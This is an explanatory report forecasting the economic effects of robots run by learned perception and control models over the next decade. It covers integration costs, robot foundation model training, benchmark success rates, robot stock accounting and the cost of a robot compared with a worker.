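# Robots with learned perception and control: forecasting their economic effects over the next decade

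## What is being forecast, and why would learned control change it?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine that factories use to weld, paint, move and assemble things. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counts these machines every year and defines one as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes" (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn. Professional service robots do commercial work outside industrial automation, such as moving goods through a hospital or cleaning floors. Humanoids have a body, arms and usually legs arranged like a person's.

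Most industrial robots today repeat motions that an engineer programmed. In the past few years, researchers have built models that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion, after training on large amounts of images, text and recorded robot movement. If these models work well enough and cheaply enough, firms could automate many physical jobs that have never been worth programming a robot to do. The forecast covers how far this automation will go between the end of 2026 and about 2036, and how it will affect output, employment and pay.

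### Inside a conventional robot cell

A robot cell is an area of factory floor, traditionally caged, with a robot arm in the middle. The arm finds its part because something else puts the part in the same place every time. Production Machining's *Handling Parts In A Robotic Cell* explains that in simpler cells the arm needs only a correct program and parts placed accurately on the conveyor or pallet. The cage is there because a conventional arm does not detect people in its way.

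An operator programs the arm by driving it from point to point with a handheld control unit called a teach pendant, recording each position until the points trace the whole path. *Traditional robot programming vs AI & machine vision*, an article on IFR's website, describes a part with three weld seams that took an hour and 35 minutes to program this way. Complicated parts can take days or months, and the cell produces nothing in the meantime. Programmers can work in a simulated copy of the cell instead, but real clamps and parts always differ a little from the copy, so someone still has to correct the program on the real arm. The article's writer works for Abagy, which sells software that it says can plan such welds in ten minutes from a 3D model and a scan. That figure is a sales claim, but the older method she describes is ordinary shop-floor practice.

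Writing the program is also a small part of the effort. *BANSAI* (2024), a research paper on why factories have been slow to use AI in robot programming, follows a workstation from conception to production, a process that also includes acceptance tests and safety certification. Manufacturers often hire specialist firms, called integrators, to do all this. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) draws on interviews with robot makers, robot users and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large robot maker said that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot, which would make it at least 80% of the combined cost. The federation's general secretary, Susanne Bieller, gives a lower figure in IFR's *AI in robotics*, where she says that programming and integration make up 50–70% of the cost of a robot application. The estimates probably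 differ because the two sources define an application differently. By either estimate, the engineering costs at least as much as the equipment.

Much of that cost recurs when the product changes. A consumer goods maker told Sanneman and colleagues that adding a new object to the line often means redesigning the whole cell around a new gripper. The same company had a camera system that failed after small changes to the parts, and said a minor change in the factory's lighting could also stop such a system. A car maker said it was often cheaper to scrap every robot on a dismantled line than to reuse them. Nine interviews from six years ago are limited evidence, but they explain well enough why robots are concentrated where one product runs for years.

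### Welding a seam and emptying a bin

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, uses the standard example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm has to be strong and exact, but it needs no information about the car. If the frame is missing, the arm will go through the same welding motions unless a separate sensor stops it.

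In the second, a robot must take a bottle, a book and a bag of crisps out of a bin where they lie in a heap. It has to tell the objects apart, choose an uncovered spot to grip, reach in without hitting the bin wall, squeeze hard enough to lift the book but not so hard that it crushes the crisps, and notice if an object slips. The right motion depends on how the heap lies at that moment, so nobody can record it in advance, even though the task takes no more strength or precision than the weld.

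Industry has paid a good deal to avoid the problem. An electronics manufacturer in the 2020 interviews was buying shaped inlays for its part boxes so that parts would lie where a robot could grip them, and it called the inlays wasteful and expensive. Over half of the companies said they were still working towards general bin picking.

Hardware also matters. Several of the same companies complained that grippers were far inferior to hands. Later experience suggests, though, that roboticists blamed hardware too much. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks recalls assuming that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations.

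The obstacle grows with the variety of the work. Bieller points out that plenty of pick-and-place work needs no AI, and that the case for AI strengthens as parts and surroundings become less predictable. Warehouses are somewhere in the middle of this range. Amazon's Vulcan arm already picks mixed goods from warehouse shelves, and calls for a person when it finds an item it cannot handle. Homes and building sites are much less predictable than warehouses.

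### Training one model for many tasks

Robots that responded to their surroundings used to need several separate pieces of software. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model detects objects, another program plans the sequence of actions, and a third controls the motors, each built for the specific task. A robot foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, combines much of this in a single network. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence trained one such model.

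It begins with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures. That training provides general knowledge, such as what a mug or a fridge door looks like, but nothing about how to move an arm. The starting model for π0.7 has about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the company adds a smaller network of 860 million parameters to produce motion.

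Next comes robot data. A person teleoperates a robot through a task, that is, controls it from a distance, while the system records what the cameras saw, where the joints were and which commands the person gave. Training then adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probability to the recorded commands:

$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to maximise}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(A_i \mid O_i, C_i;\, \theta)$$

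Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $N$ for the number of recorded moments. For each moment $i$, $O_i$ is what the robot had just observed, $C_i$ is the instruction and any other context, $A_i$ is the short run of commands that followed, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to those commands. The motion network optimises an approximation to this objective. π0.7 predicts 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, and then the model predicts again from new pictures, so if somebody nudges the mug, the next prediction is based on its new position.

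Teleoperation is slow, so the company adds cheaper material: videos of people doing chores, web data, and recordings of its robots' own attempts, including failures. A model trained on all of this without labels would mix good and bad technique, so the company labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, then prompts the trained model for quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts, performance fell on every task they compared.

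Other developers start from models that generate video or from very large simulations. Rivière and Denain think all these developers are betting that broad pretraining gives a better robot than training from scratch on each task.

The last stage is fine-tuning, further training on demonstrations of the one task the robot will do. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain wrote that the best results on hard tasks still depended on it. Two months later, without fine-tuning, π0.7 matched several models that had each been fine-tuned for a single task, though its training data already included examples of those tasks.

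### The hypothesis under test

Physical Intelligence (2026) compares building robots to building apps. A programmer who wants an app to understand language can call an existing language model, while a robot builder has had to assemble controllers, data and models almost from scratch for each application. The commercial hypothesis is that one general model can replace much of that work, so that adding a task takes hours of demonstrations instead of weeks of engineering. The company sells such a model, so its confidence in the hypothesis is not evidence for or against it.

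Rivière and Denain cite an independent comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a fine-tuned pretrained model equalled or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks. This is good evidence that pretraining helps, but it does not establish how much work each new task still requires, which is the quantity an economic forecast needs.

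Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) found in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* that pretrained models failed at many new tasks when they had no data on them. After one demonstration, the robot attempted roughly the right thing, but in some cases it succeeded less than 5% of the time. The robot then practised by itself, correcting its motions according to whether it succeeded. This raised success rates substantially in simulation, and about six hours of practice improved performance on a real two-armed robot. Tasks that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

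Commercial users are in a similar position. The two firms that Physical Intelligence presents as partners, one folding laundry and one packing orders, both fine-tune the model on their own task and keep remote staff to step in. So present systems do not offer the strong version of the hypothesis, a robot that does whatever one asks of it. The weaker version, in which each new task gets much cheaper to add, looks plausible and would be enough to change the economics.

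How much learned control would save depends on the customer. Bieller's article, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, reports experts' estimates that AI could eventually halve robot programming time. By her figures, halving the whole cost of programming and integration would cut the cost of an application by 25–35%, and halving programming alone would cut it by less. A better model doesn't make safety certification or conveyors cheaper. The saving is modest for a car plant that runs one line for seven years. But a small firm whose products change every few weeks has to pay for engineering each time, so cheaper task changes could decide whether a robot is worth buying. Sanneman and colleagues quote a 1997 OECD figure that small and medium-sized firms held 60–70% of manufacturing jobs in rich countries.

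### From a working robot to an economic effect

Suppose the hypothesis holds. Several more things have to happen before anyone could see it in national statistics, and a forecast has to take a position on each:

1. The robot can do the task, reliably and at a useful speed, in the places where the work takes place.
2. It does so for less than a worker costs, counting engineering, upkeep and human help as well as the purchase price.
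3. Manufacturers can build enough of them.
4. Firms and households adopt them, which can mean rearranging the work, training staff and satisfying safety inspectors.
5. Output, jobs and pay respond.

A demonstration video is evidence only about capability, and often weak evidence, since a robot that succeeds at a task on film may often fail at it in daily use. Economic effects also depend on cost, production and adoption, and each added condition lowers the probability that all of them are met. If each of the four had a 70% chance of being met for some occupation by 2036, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%.

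The conditions are not independent, which makes the real figure higher. Cheaper robots attract more buyers, and more buyers justify more factories. Robots in use also produce training data. The order-packing firm, for example, trains its model on cases where its staff intervened. The conditions also change at different speeds. The same firm has deployed three generations of the model, but expanding gearbox production means building factories, which is slower than updating software.

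### Robots in use and robots installed

Forecasts of robot numbers can refer to either of two easily confused measures. The operational stock is the number of robots in use at a given time, and installations are the number that go into service in a year. According to the IFR's September 2026 press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the stock grew 9% to 5 million in 2025, and factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year. The effect of robots on output and jobs depends mainly on the stock, while robot makers' revenue depends mainly on installations.

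Nobody counts the stock directly, except to some extent in Japan, where the national association reports its own figure. For other countries the federation adds up the last 12 years of installations, as Müller explains, on the assumption that every robot works for exactly 12 years and then disappears:

$$\text{stock}_t = \text{stock}_{t-1} + \text{installations}_t - \text{installations}_{t-12}$$

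The published figures imply that the method counted nearly 200,000 robots as retired in 2025. Even if installations immediately doubled to 1.2 million a year, and retirements stayed the same, the stock would take about five years to double. The stock would also keep growing for some time if installations stayed at the 2025 rate. The total for the end of 2036 will consist of the robots installed from 2025 to 2036, so twelve years at that rate would bring it to about 7.2 million.

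The 12-year rule is less reliable for newer machines. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be nearer 15 years, but Müller expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five. If firms installed 100,000 such robots a year, the rule would eventually give a total of 1.2 million in use when fewer than 500,000 were working. Adding the totals for industrial and service robots also counts mobile robots with arms twice, because the federation counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

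### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work, such as unloading a container, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Robots take over individual tasks. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but Rivière and Denain note that it works by itself only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place first. In the factories that Sanneman and colleagues studied, people still moved material between cells, cleaned and maintained the machines, and dealt with faults.

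If a robot does a task that fills 40% of a worker's shift, the employer saves at most 40% of that worker's time, and saves a wage only by regrouping the remaining work among fewer people. That may be easy in a warehouse with thirty unloaders, but in a workshop with one, the worker will more likely do something else for part of the day. Some of the work may also move elsewhere, as when the order-packing robots ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy and remote workers handled the rest.

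## What can robots run by learned models do reliably today?

A forecaster judging whether a robot can do a job needs to know how often it succeeds, how fast it works, and whether it still succeeds when the objects or the room change. Developers rarely measure transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were missing from the training data.

Rivière and Denain looked for this evidence on 14 tasks in their February 2026 assessment. They chose tasks that matter economically and on which public evidence exists, then defined each one and set a minimum standard for it. For every task, they took the best robot of any shape and collected what they could find on its success rate, speed, cost and transfer. They left out robots that follow a script or are controlled by a remote operator, and therefore most industrial robots. They assigned each task to one of five levels.

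| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
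| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet safety and quality standards | Picking and placing items of varied weight and fragility; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two levels. Warehouse picking is the only one of the eleven object-handling tasks in those levels. It is a simple task, and the warehouse's owner can arrange the space around the robot.

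The levels depend a good deal on how each task is defined. Folding laundry counts even if the robot takes ten times as long as a person, while picking has to succeed more than 99% of the time, and cooking includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. The quality of the evidence also varies. The success rate for warehouse picking, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists. For airport wheelchairs and underwater vehicles, Rivière and Denain reasonably inferred high reliability from customers' continued use, but this doesn't give a specific success rate.

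### Success rates and speeds

The best figures for long runs come from folding cloth. A robot from DYNA Robotics, a Californian company, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. It folded 99.4% of them correctly, which leaves about five failures. The company says the robot works at roughly 60% of a person's speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would take about a minute. That is slow for folding a napkin, so either the fold is elaborate or the comparison favors the robot.

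DYNA's robots then worked for a commercial laundry, folding over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, 99% of which passed on quality. These are the company's own figures, though paying clients would probably have noticed a much lower pass rate. Rivière and Denain regard this as the strongest evidence of sustained real-world folding, but it covers only flat, uniform pieces of cloth.

Success rates fall as the clothes get more varied. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. They took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

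The same company tried the tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", which include turning a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning one pretrained model on each task, using less than nine hours of recorded data for most of them. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the task on average. Few employers could use a robot that fails about half the time, though the result is impressive as research given how little data it took.

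The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. The model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. The Toyota Research Institute's much larger comparison of a pretrained model with single-task models also favoured pretraining, so this part of the case for robot foundation models looks solid.

Most of these robots are three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think speed is a smaller obstacle than reliability, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer day makes up for only part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does as much as a typical worker does in 6.7 hours, and one at a tenth of human speed does as much as the worker does in two. In a one-hour uncut recording, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy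 of 95%. At that rate it would need about 32 hours to match one eight-hour shift.

### How many trials a success rate needs

Most published success rates are based on few trials. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers usually run fewer than 15 per evaluation. If trials are independent, a robot with a true success rate of $p$ has a $p^n$ chance of succeeding $n$ times in a row. For $p = 0.82$ and $n = 15$, that is about 5%, so a robot with a perfect score in 15 trials could still fail almost one time in five.

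Setting $p^n = 0.05$ also gives the number of trials needed to support a stronger claim. Showing 99% reliability at this standard takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. DYNA's towel result easily has enough attempts, but hardly any other result for a learned manipulation model comes close.

The choice of judges also matters. RoboArena, an earlier contest between robot models, relied on volunteers to compare pairs of models. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as judges but often did not finish their assigned evaluations.

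### Blind tests in ordinary buildings

The largest independent test so far, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026), ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. It used a network of robots in offices, homes, food courts, parks and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China, operated by up to 30 full-time staff. The test covered five robot foundation models, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and three general AI models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The robots were a cheap single arm, a research arm, a two-armed machine and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

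In the open part of the test, an operator made up a task from whatever objects were at hand and wrote an instruction for it. Two models, neither trained on that task, then attempted it one after the other on the same robot with the same setup. The operator did not know which model was which. The team ran 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which ranged from picking things up to using tools. The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that operators had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks the operators thought to request. It is, however, close to the rate implied by the Stanford AI Index figure in the headline of Ticong (2026), *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

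The results were much better when the models had a chance to learn the task. The team collected 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, fine-tuned every robot foundation model on them and ran 25 trials per task. The best model on each robot averaged:

- 93.6% on the two-armed robot (π0.5)
- 84.0% on the research arm (π0.5)
- 82.4% on the cheap arm (GR00T N1.7)
- 0% on the humanoid, where no model completed any of the five tasks

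These results are good evidence that a robot can now learn a short task from a hundred demonstrations. But the demonstrations were recorded at the test site on the same robot, so the figures measure how well the robot repeats a task when the objects' positions vary somewhat, and don't show whether it could do the task in a new building.

The models' success also varied widely between tasks, so a customer who sees a model do one task well learns little about how it will do on others. On the research arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker pen into its holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

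*WLA³* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer. Its developers fine-tuned several models on six tasks, then changed the objects' positions, the lighting and the background. Their own model succeeded 81.9% of the time and π0.5 about 66%. The developers ran these trials themselves, and both the tasks and the robot differ from RoboColosseum's, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much the changes lowered success rates.

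### General AI models controlling robots

The three general models did surprisingly well against specialist robot foundation models. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further 394 times and the specialist 265 times, with the rest tied. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 and 12 percentage points more progress than the specialists, while Grok 4.7 made less. General models are therefore a second way to improve robots.

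That approach has improved quickly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that on the RoboDojo benchmark a previous-generation model scored 0.88% and Astra scored 22.48% with the same controls. The best scores on three other broad benchmarks were between 17% and 23%. Several of the simulations in the survey pause while the model computes its next action, but real surroundings keep changing. On hard routes in one such simulation, vision-language models finished safely 19.8% of the time with the pause and 0.7% without it.

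To get around the slowness, a fast robot model can control the movement while a general model supervises. In Anthropic's tests, the combined system did worse than the robot model alone, and earlier supervisors removed most of the robot model's value. The best current supervisors closed most of that gap and helped on tasks the robot model could not do alone.

### The newest robot models

RoboColosseum did not test any of the newest robot models, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well they perform. The version of π0.5 that it tested belongs to a line that Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025. Google DeepMind released its latest model on 10 November 2026, two weeks after the trials ended. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. Nobody has yet published a blind test of it on the scale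 of RoboColosseum.

The evidence for π0.7 comes from Physical Intelligence's own trials. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and fall to 60–80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In one trial, a pair of heavy industrial arms folded shirts, although the company's only recordings of laundry folding came from much smaller robots. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who also knew the task only from the smaller robots.

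The robot still needed help with longer unseen tasks. When staff simply told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used the instructions from those sessions to train a planning model to prompt the robot in place of a person.

The company that developed π0.7 also admits that it can't always tell which tasks were absent from the training data. A search of that data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from a public dataset. This matters less to customers than to scientists, since customers only need the robot to do the task. A bigger problem for forecasting is that the company chose the tasks and ran the trials on its own robots. An outsider who tried π0.7 on a random chore in a random building would probably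 see a success rate below 60–80%, though well above what older models managed in the autumn.

The reliability of three other companies' robots is harder to judge. Figure's humanoid has loaded and unloaded a dishwasher about 40% slower than a person, but only in familiar kitchens and without the cutlery. Skild AI has shown a robot putting earphones into their charging case, at least three times slower than a person. Generalist AI pretrains its models on many recordings from real robots. Nguyen and colleagues call demonstrations from companies including Skild and Generalist compelling, but say that establishing their reliability in real use remains a fundamental challenge.

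There is better evidence that new tasks are getting easier to add. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence let outside firms fine-tune its models. The firms collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that after four days of this, a two-armed machine made by the robot maker Almond could remove rough edges from some of its own parts. The announcement gives no success rates, so reliable performance may take longer than four days.

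### Why grasping a glass is harder than crossing a room

Rivière and Denain judge navigation to be well ahead of manipulation, for mostly physical reasons. They point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Many tasks succeed or fail in the last few millimetres. When Nguyen and colleagues had the research arm close a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven.

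The robot also has to press on things with the right force. Suppose two fingers hold a glass of mass $m$, each pushing with force $N$. Friction keeps the glass from slipping only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a 300-gram glass with $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to push with about 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and $\mu$ drops to 0.2, the requirement rises to 7.4 newtons, and a very thin glass may not stand much more than that. A camera gives only indirect information about $\mu$. A wheeled robot has a similar unknown under its tyres, but it usually has far more room for error.

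Contact with objects makes training harder as well. Navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to real robots fairly reliably, so developers can train them in software at low cost. Grasping skills transfer less well, so developers need recordings from real machines. Mistakes are also harder to undo when a robot handles objects. A delivery robot that drifts to the left can steer back, but a robot that drops an egg can't repair it.

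Then there is the length of the task. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps at 99% each:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

If a robot can't recover from a failed step, a 99% success rate per step means it fails nearly one in five 20-step tasks. At 95% per step, it completes only 36% of them. To complete 99%, it would need a success rate of 99.95% per step.

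If a robot can notice and repair half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. Real steps also aren't independent. One cause, such as bad lighting, may spoil several steps of the same attempt, which makes complete success more common than the formula predicts. But a shirt laid down slightly crooked makes every later fold harder. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a benchmark on which learned models succeeded less often as tasks got longer, and a general model that directed the steps recovered part of the loss.

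The formula also helps explain which manipulation tasks are already commercial. Picking an item from a shelf and folding a towel are short tasks, and the robot starts over with each new item, so a failure affects only one item. Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones.

### Will more data be enough?

Roboticists disagree about what it would take for robots to do the harder tasks. Many companies are pursuing larger models trained on more and broader data. Ai and colleagues tested part of this approach by training one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first version did clearly worse on unseen tasks, although both had the same amount of data. They also trained models on the best 30% of their laundry recordings, then on larger portions up to the whole set. Performance kept improving even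 though the average recording got worse, provided that each recording was labeled for speed and quality.

These experiments come from one company and a handful of tasks, but they suggest that developers can use cheap, imperfect data. The cheapest is film of people at work. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn from videos of people as the models grow. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced a model pretrained on over a million hours of video from cameras worn by people. The company says it has found the first true scaling law in robotics, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance. The claim comes from a press release, and other groups would have to reproduce the relation before forecasters could extrapolate from it.

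Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this is still far too little data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a language model. Dyna's million hours come to about 170 years of waking life, so the gap is nearly 600-fold by this crude measure. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots doing useful work, so that they collect data on the job.

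Physical Intelligence replies that a model can learn general physical skills from sufficiently varied data, without an example of everything, and then learn each new task from hours of data. The Olympic results partly support this, since nine hours of data produced a robot that succeeded 52% of the time. Nobody knows yet how much more data, or what kind, would raise that to 99%.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, has a different objection, that human touch is so intricate that robots lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Clara Collier summarizes his argument this way in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her interview with Cotra and Lee. If he is right, more video would not help much, because video doesn't record touch. Most teleoperation data would also lack this information if the operator feels nothing through the controls.

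A common argument is that robots don't need the same senses as people. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and a robot hand might similarly combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared. Physical Intelligence's robots have done tasks with keys and peanut butter using only cameras, but not reliably, and the company did not show them using keys in other locks. Robots have done more with vision alone than sceptics expected, but it is still unclear whether vision is enough for 99% reliability.

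The shirt-folding trial offers a little evidence on whether robots are limited more by their hardware or by their learned models. The teleoperators had human judgement and an average of 375 hours of practice on other robots, yet they failed to fold about a fifth of the shirts. Some of those failures must be due to the arms, the grippers and the controls, which a better model would not change. But the operators were new to those arms and would presumably have improved with practice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, leans towards thinking that the models are the bigger bottleneck. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has followed self-driving cars for years, puts more weight on hands, durability and repair.

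A direct test would be to run the same model on two robots, one with touch sensors and one without, and compare them over several hundred blind trials of a task such as plugging in a floppy cable. Until someone does this, past experience with reliability may be the better guide. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that people then found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Robots that handle objects are at or below 99% on most tasks, so forecasts of when they will be dependable enough to work unsupervised should have wide error bars.

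## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

Once a robot can do a task, an employer will compare its cost with that of the person who does the task now. The fair unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of a task that a typical worker completes in one hour. A robot at half a worker's speed takes two hours to do that much, so its owner pays for two hours of machine time and two hours of supervision. The cost *c* of a human-equivalent hour is

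$$c = \frac{\dfrac{(P+I)\,a + M}{H} + \dfrac{w}{k}}{s}$$

where

- *P* is the robot's price and *I* is the integration cost, meaning everything else the buyer pays to make it work at the site
- *a* is the yearly capital charge, the fraction of that spending the owner must earn back each year, with interest, before the robot wears out
- *M* is yearly maintenance and *H* is the number of hours the robot runs in a year
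- *w* is what a supervisor costs per hour and *k* is the number of robots each supervisor looks after
- *s* is the robot's speed relative to a person

A hypothetical robot costs $30,000 to buy and $60,000 to integrate. An annual capital charge of 40% of that upfront cost, plus $6,000 for maintenance, comes to $42,000 a year, or $8.40 per hour if the robot runs 5,000 hours. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour oversees five robots, which adds $6 per robot-hour, for a total of $14.40. The robot works at half a person's speed, so the equivalent of one hour of human work costs $28.80.

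| Illustrative case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| First case, as above | $28.80 |
| Integration falls to $10,000 | $20.80 |
| Integration falls to $10,000 and each supervisor handles 20 robots | $11.80 |
| First case, but the robot runs only one shift (2,000 hours a year) | $54.00 |

The employer should compare these figures with the full cost of a worker, which is more than the wage. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies wages by 1.45 to get what American employers pay in total, using a ratio from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that ratio, the first robot costs the same as a worker whose wage is just under $20 an hour.

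Of the $28.80 hourly cost, supervision makes up $12.00, integration $9.60, the robot itself $4.80 and maintenance $2.40. Even if the robot were free, the work would still cost $24 an hour. Low humanoid prices are therefore less important than they look, at least while robots need this much engineering and attention.

### Speed and supervision

Speed has the largest effect because it divides every other cost. At a third of human speed the first case costs $43.20 an hour, and at a tenth it costs $144. Most of the robots that Rivière and Denain assessed fall in that range, so assuming half speed is generous. A few commercial robots are faster. DYNA claims 60% of human speed for its napkin folder, which would bring the cost to $24, and Amazon's Vulcan picks at close to human speed.

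A robot's hourly cost can't fall below the cost of supervising it. Even a free robot would cost $60 per human-equivalent hour if it worked at half human speed and needed a full-time operator. That is twice what the operator would cost doing the job by hand. Teleoperation therefore makes sense for collecting training data or working in dangerous places, but seldom for saving labour.

How many robots one person can supervise depends mostly on how often they fail. If a robot handles 30 items an hour, fails on 20% of them, and each failure takes the supervisor two minutes to fix, it needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, so one supervisor can manage five robots. For one supervisor to manage 20, the failure rate has to fall to 5%. Real supervisors would manage fewer, because failures sometimes coincide and a robot waiting for help produces nothing. If the order-packing robots that ran a shift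 at 96.4% autonomy worked without help for that share of the time, one supervisor could manage up to about 28 of them.

### Paying for mistakes

Some failures cost more than the supervisor's time. The robot may break a jar, or pack the wrong item without anyone noticing until the customer complains. If a worker does *n* tasks an hour, the robot makes such a mistake on a fraction *f* of its tasks, and each mistake costs *D*, then every human-equivalent hour costs an extra *n* × *f* × *D*.

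If a robot does 60 tasks an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, its mistakes add $1.20 an hour when each one costs $2, and $12 an hour when each costs $20, which is as much as all the supervision in the first case. People make mistakes too, so the employer should count only the difference between the cost of the robot's mistakes and the cost of a worker's.

This is why the same success rate can be fine for one job and useless for another. A badly folded towel takes only a few seconds to refold, so a 99% success rate is enough. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL has humanoids inserting connectors into battery packs, with a claimed 99% reliability at human speed. Whether this saves money depends on how many bad connections CATL catches before the packs leave the line.

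### What robots sell for

Humanoid robot prices differ about tenfold. Unitree, the Chinese maker that shipped the most humanoids in 2025, publishes its prices, as does 1X, which makes a home robot called NEO. The price of Unitree's full-size H2 comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of robotics news, and the other three prices come from Rivière and Denain.

| Robot | Description | Price |
|---|---|---|
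| Unitree G1 | Small humanoid | from $13,500 |
| 1X NEO | Home humanoid | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Unitree H2 | Full-size humanoid | $29,900 |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | Robot shown making beds | $40,000 |
| Figure 03 | Full-size humanoid | $130,000 |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Machine for unloading boxes | $300,000–500,000 (estimate) |

Tesla reportedly aims to sell its Optimus humanoid for $20,000, though the actual price may differ. The company began building production-quality units in autumn 2026. Public prices for conventional industrial arms are scarcer because their makers usually quote a price for each order.

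The cheapest machines are not equipped for much work. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, but at that price it has no jointed hands, and its arms lift only about 2 kilograms. Robotics Center's *Unitree G1 Humanoid* lists an American reseller's price for it, starting at $21,500. The battery lasts about two hours and, judging by its capacity and charger, takes nearly as long to recharge, so without spare batteries the robot could work about 12 or 13 hours a day. Unitree's share prospectus, in an English translation posted by saranormous (2026), lists research, teaching, performances and services as the main uses of its humanoids. Although the G1's price is good evidence of what a humanoid body costs, it is weak evidence of the cost of a robot that can do useful work.

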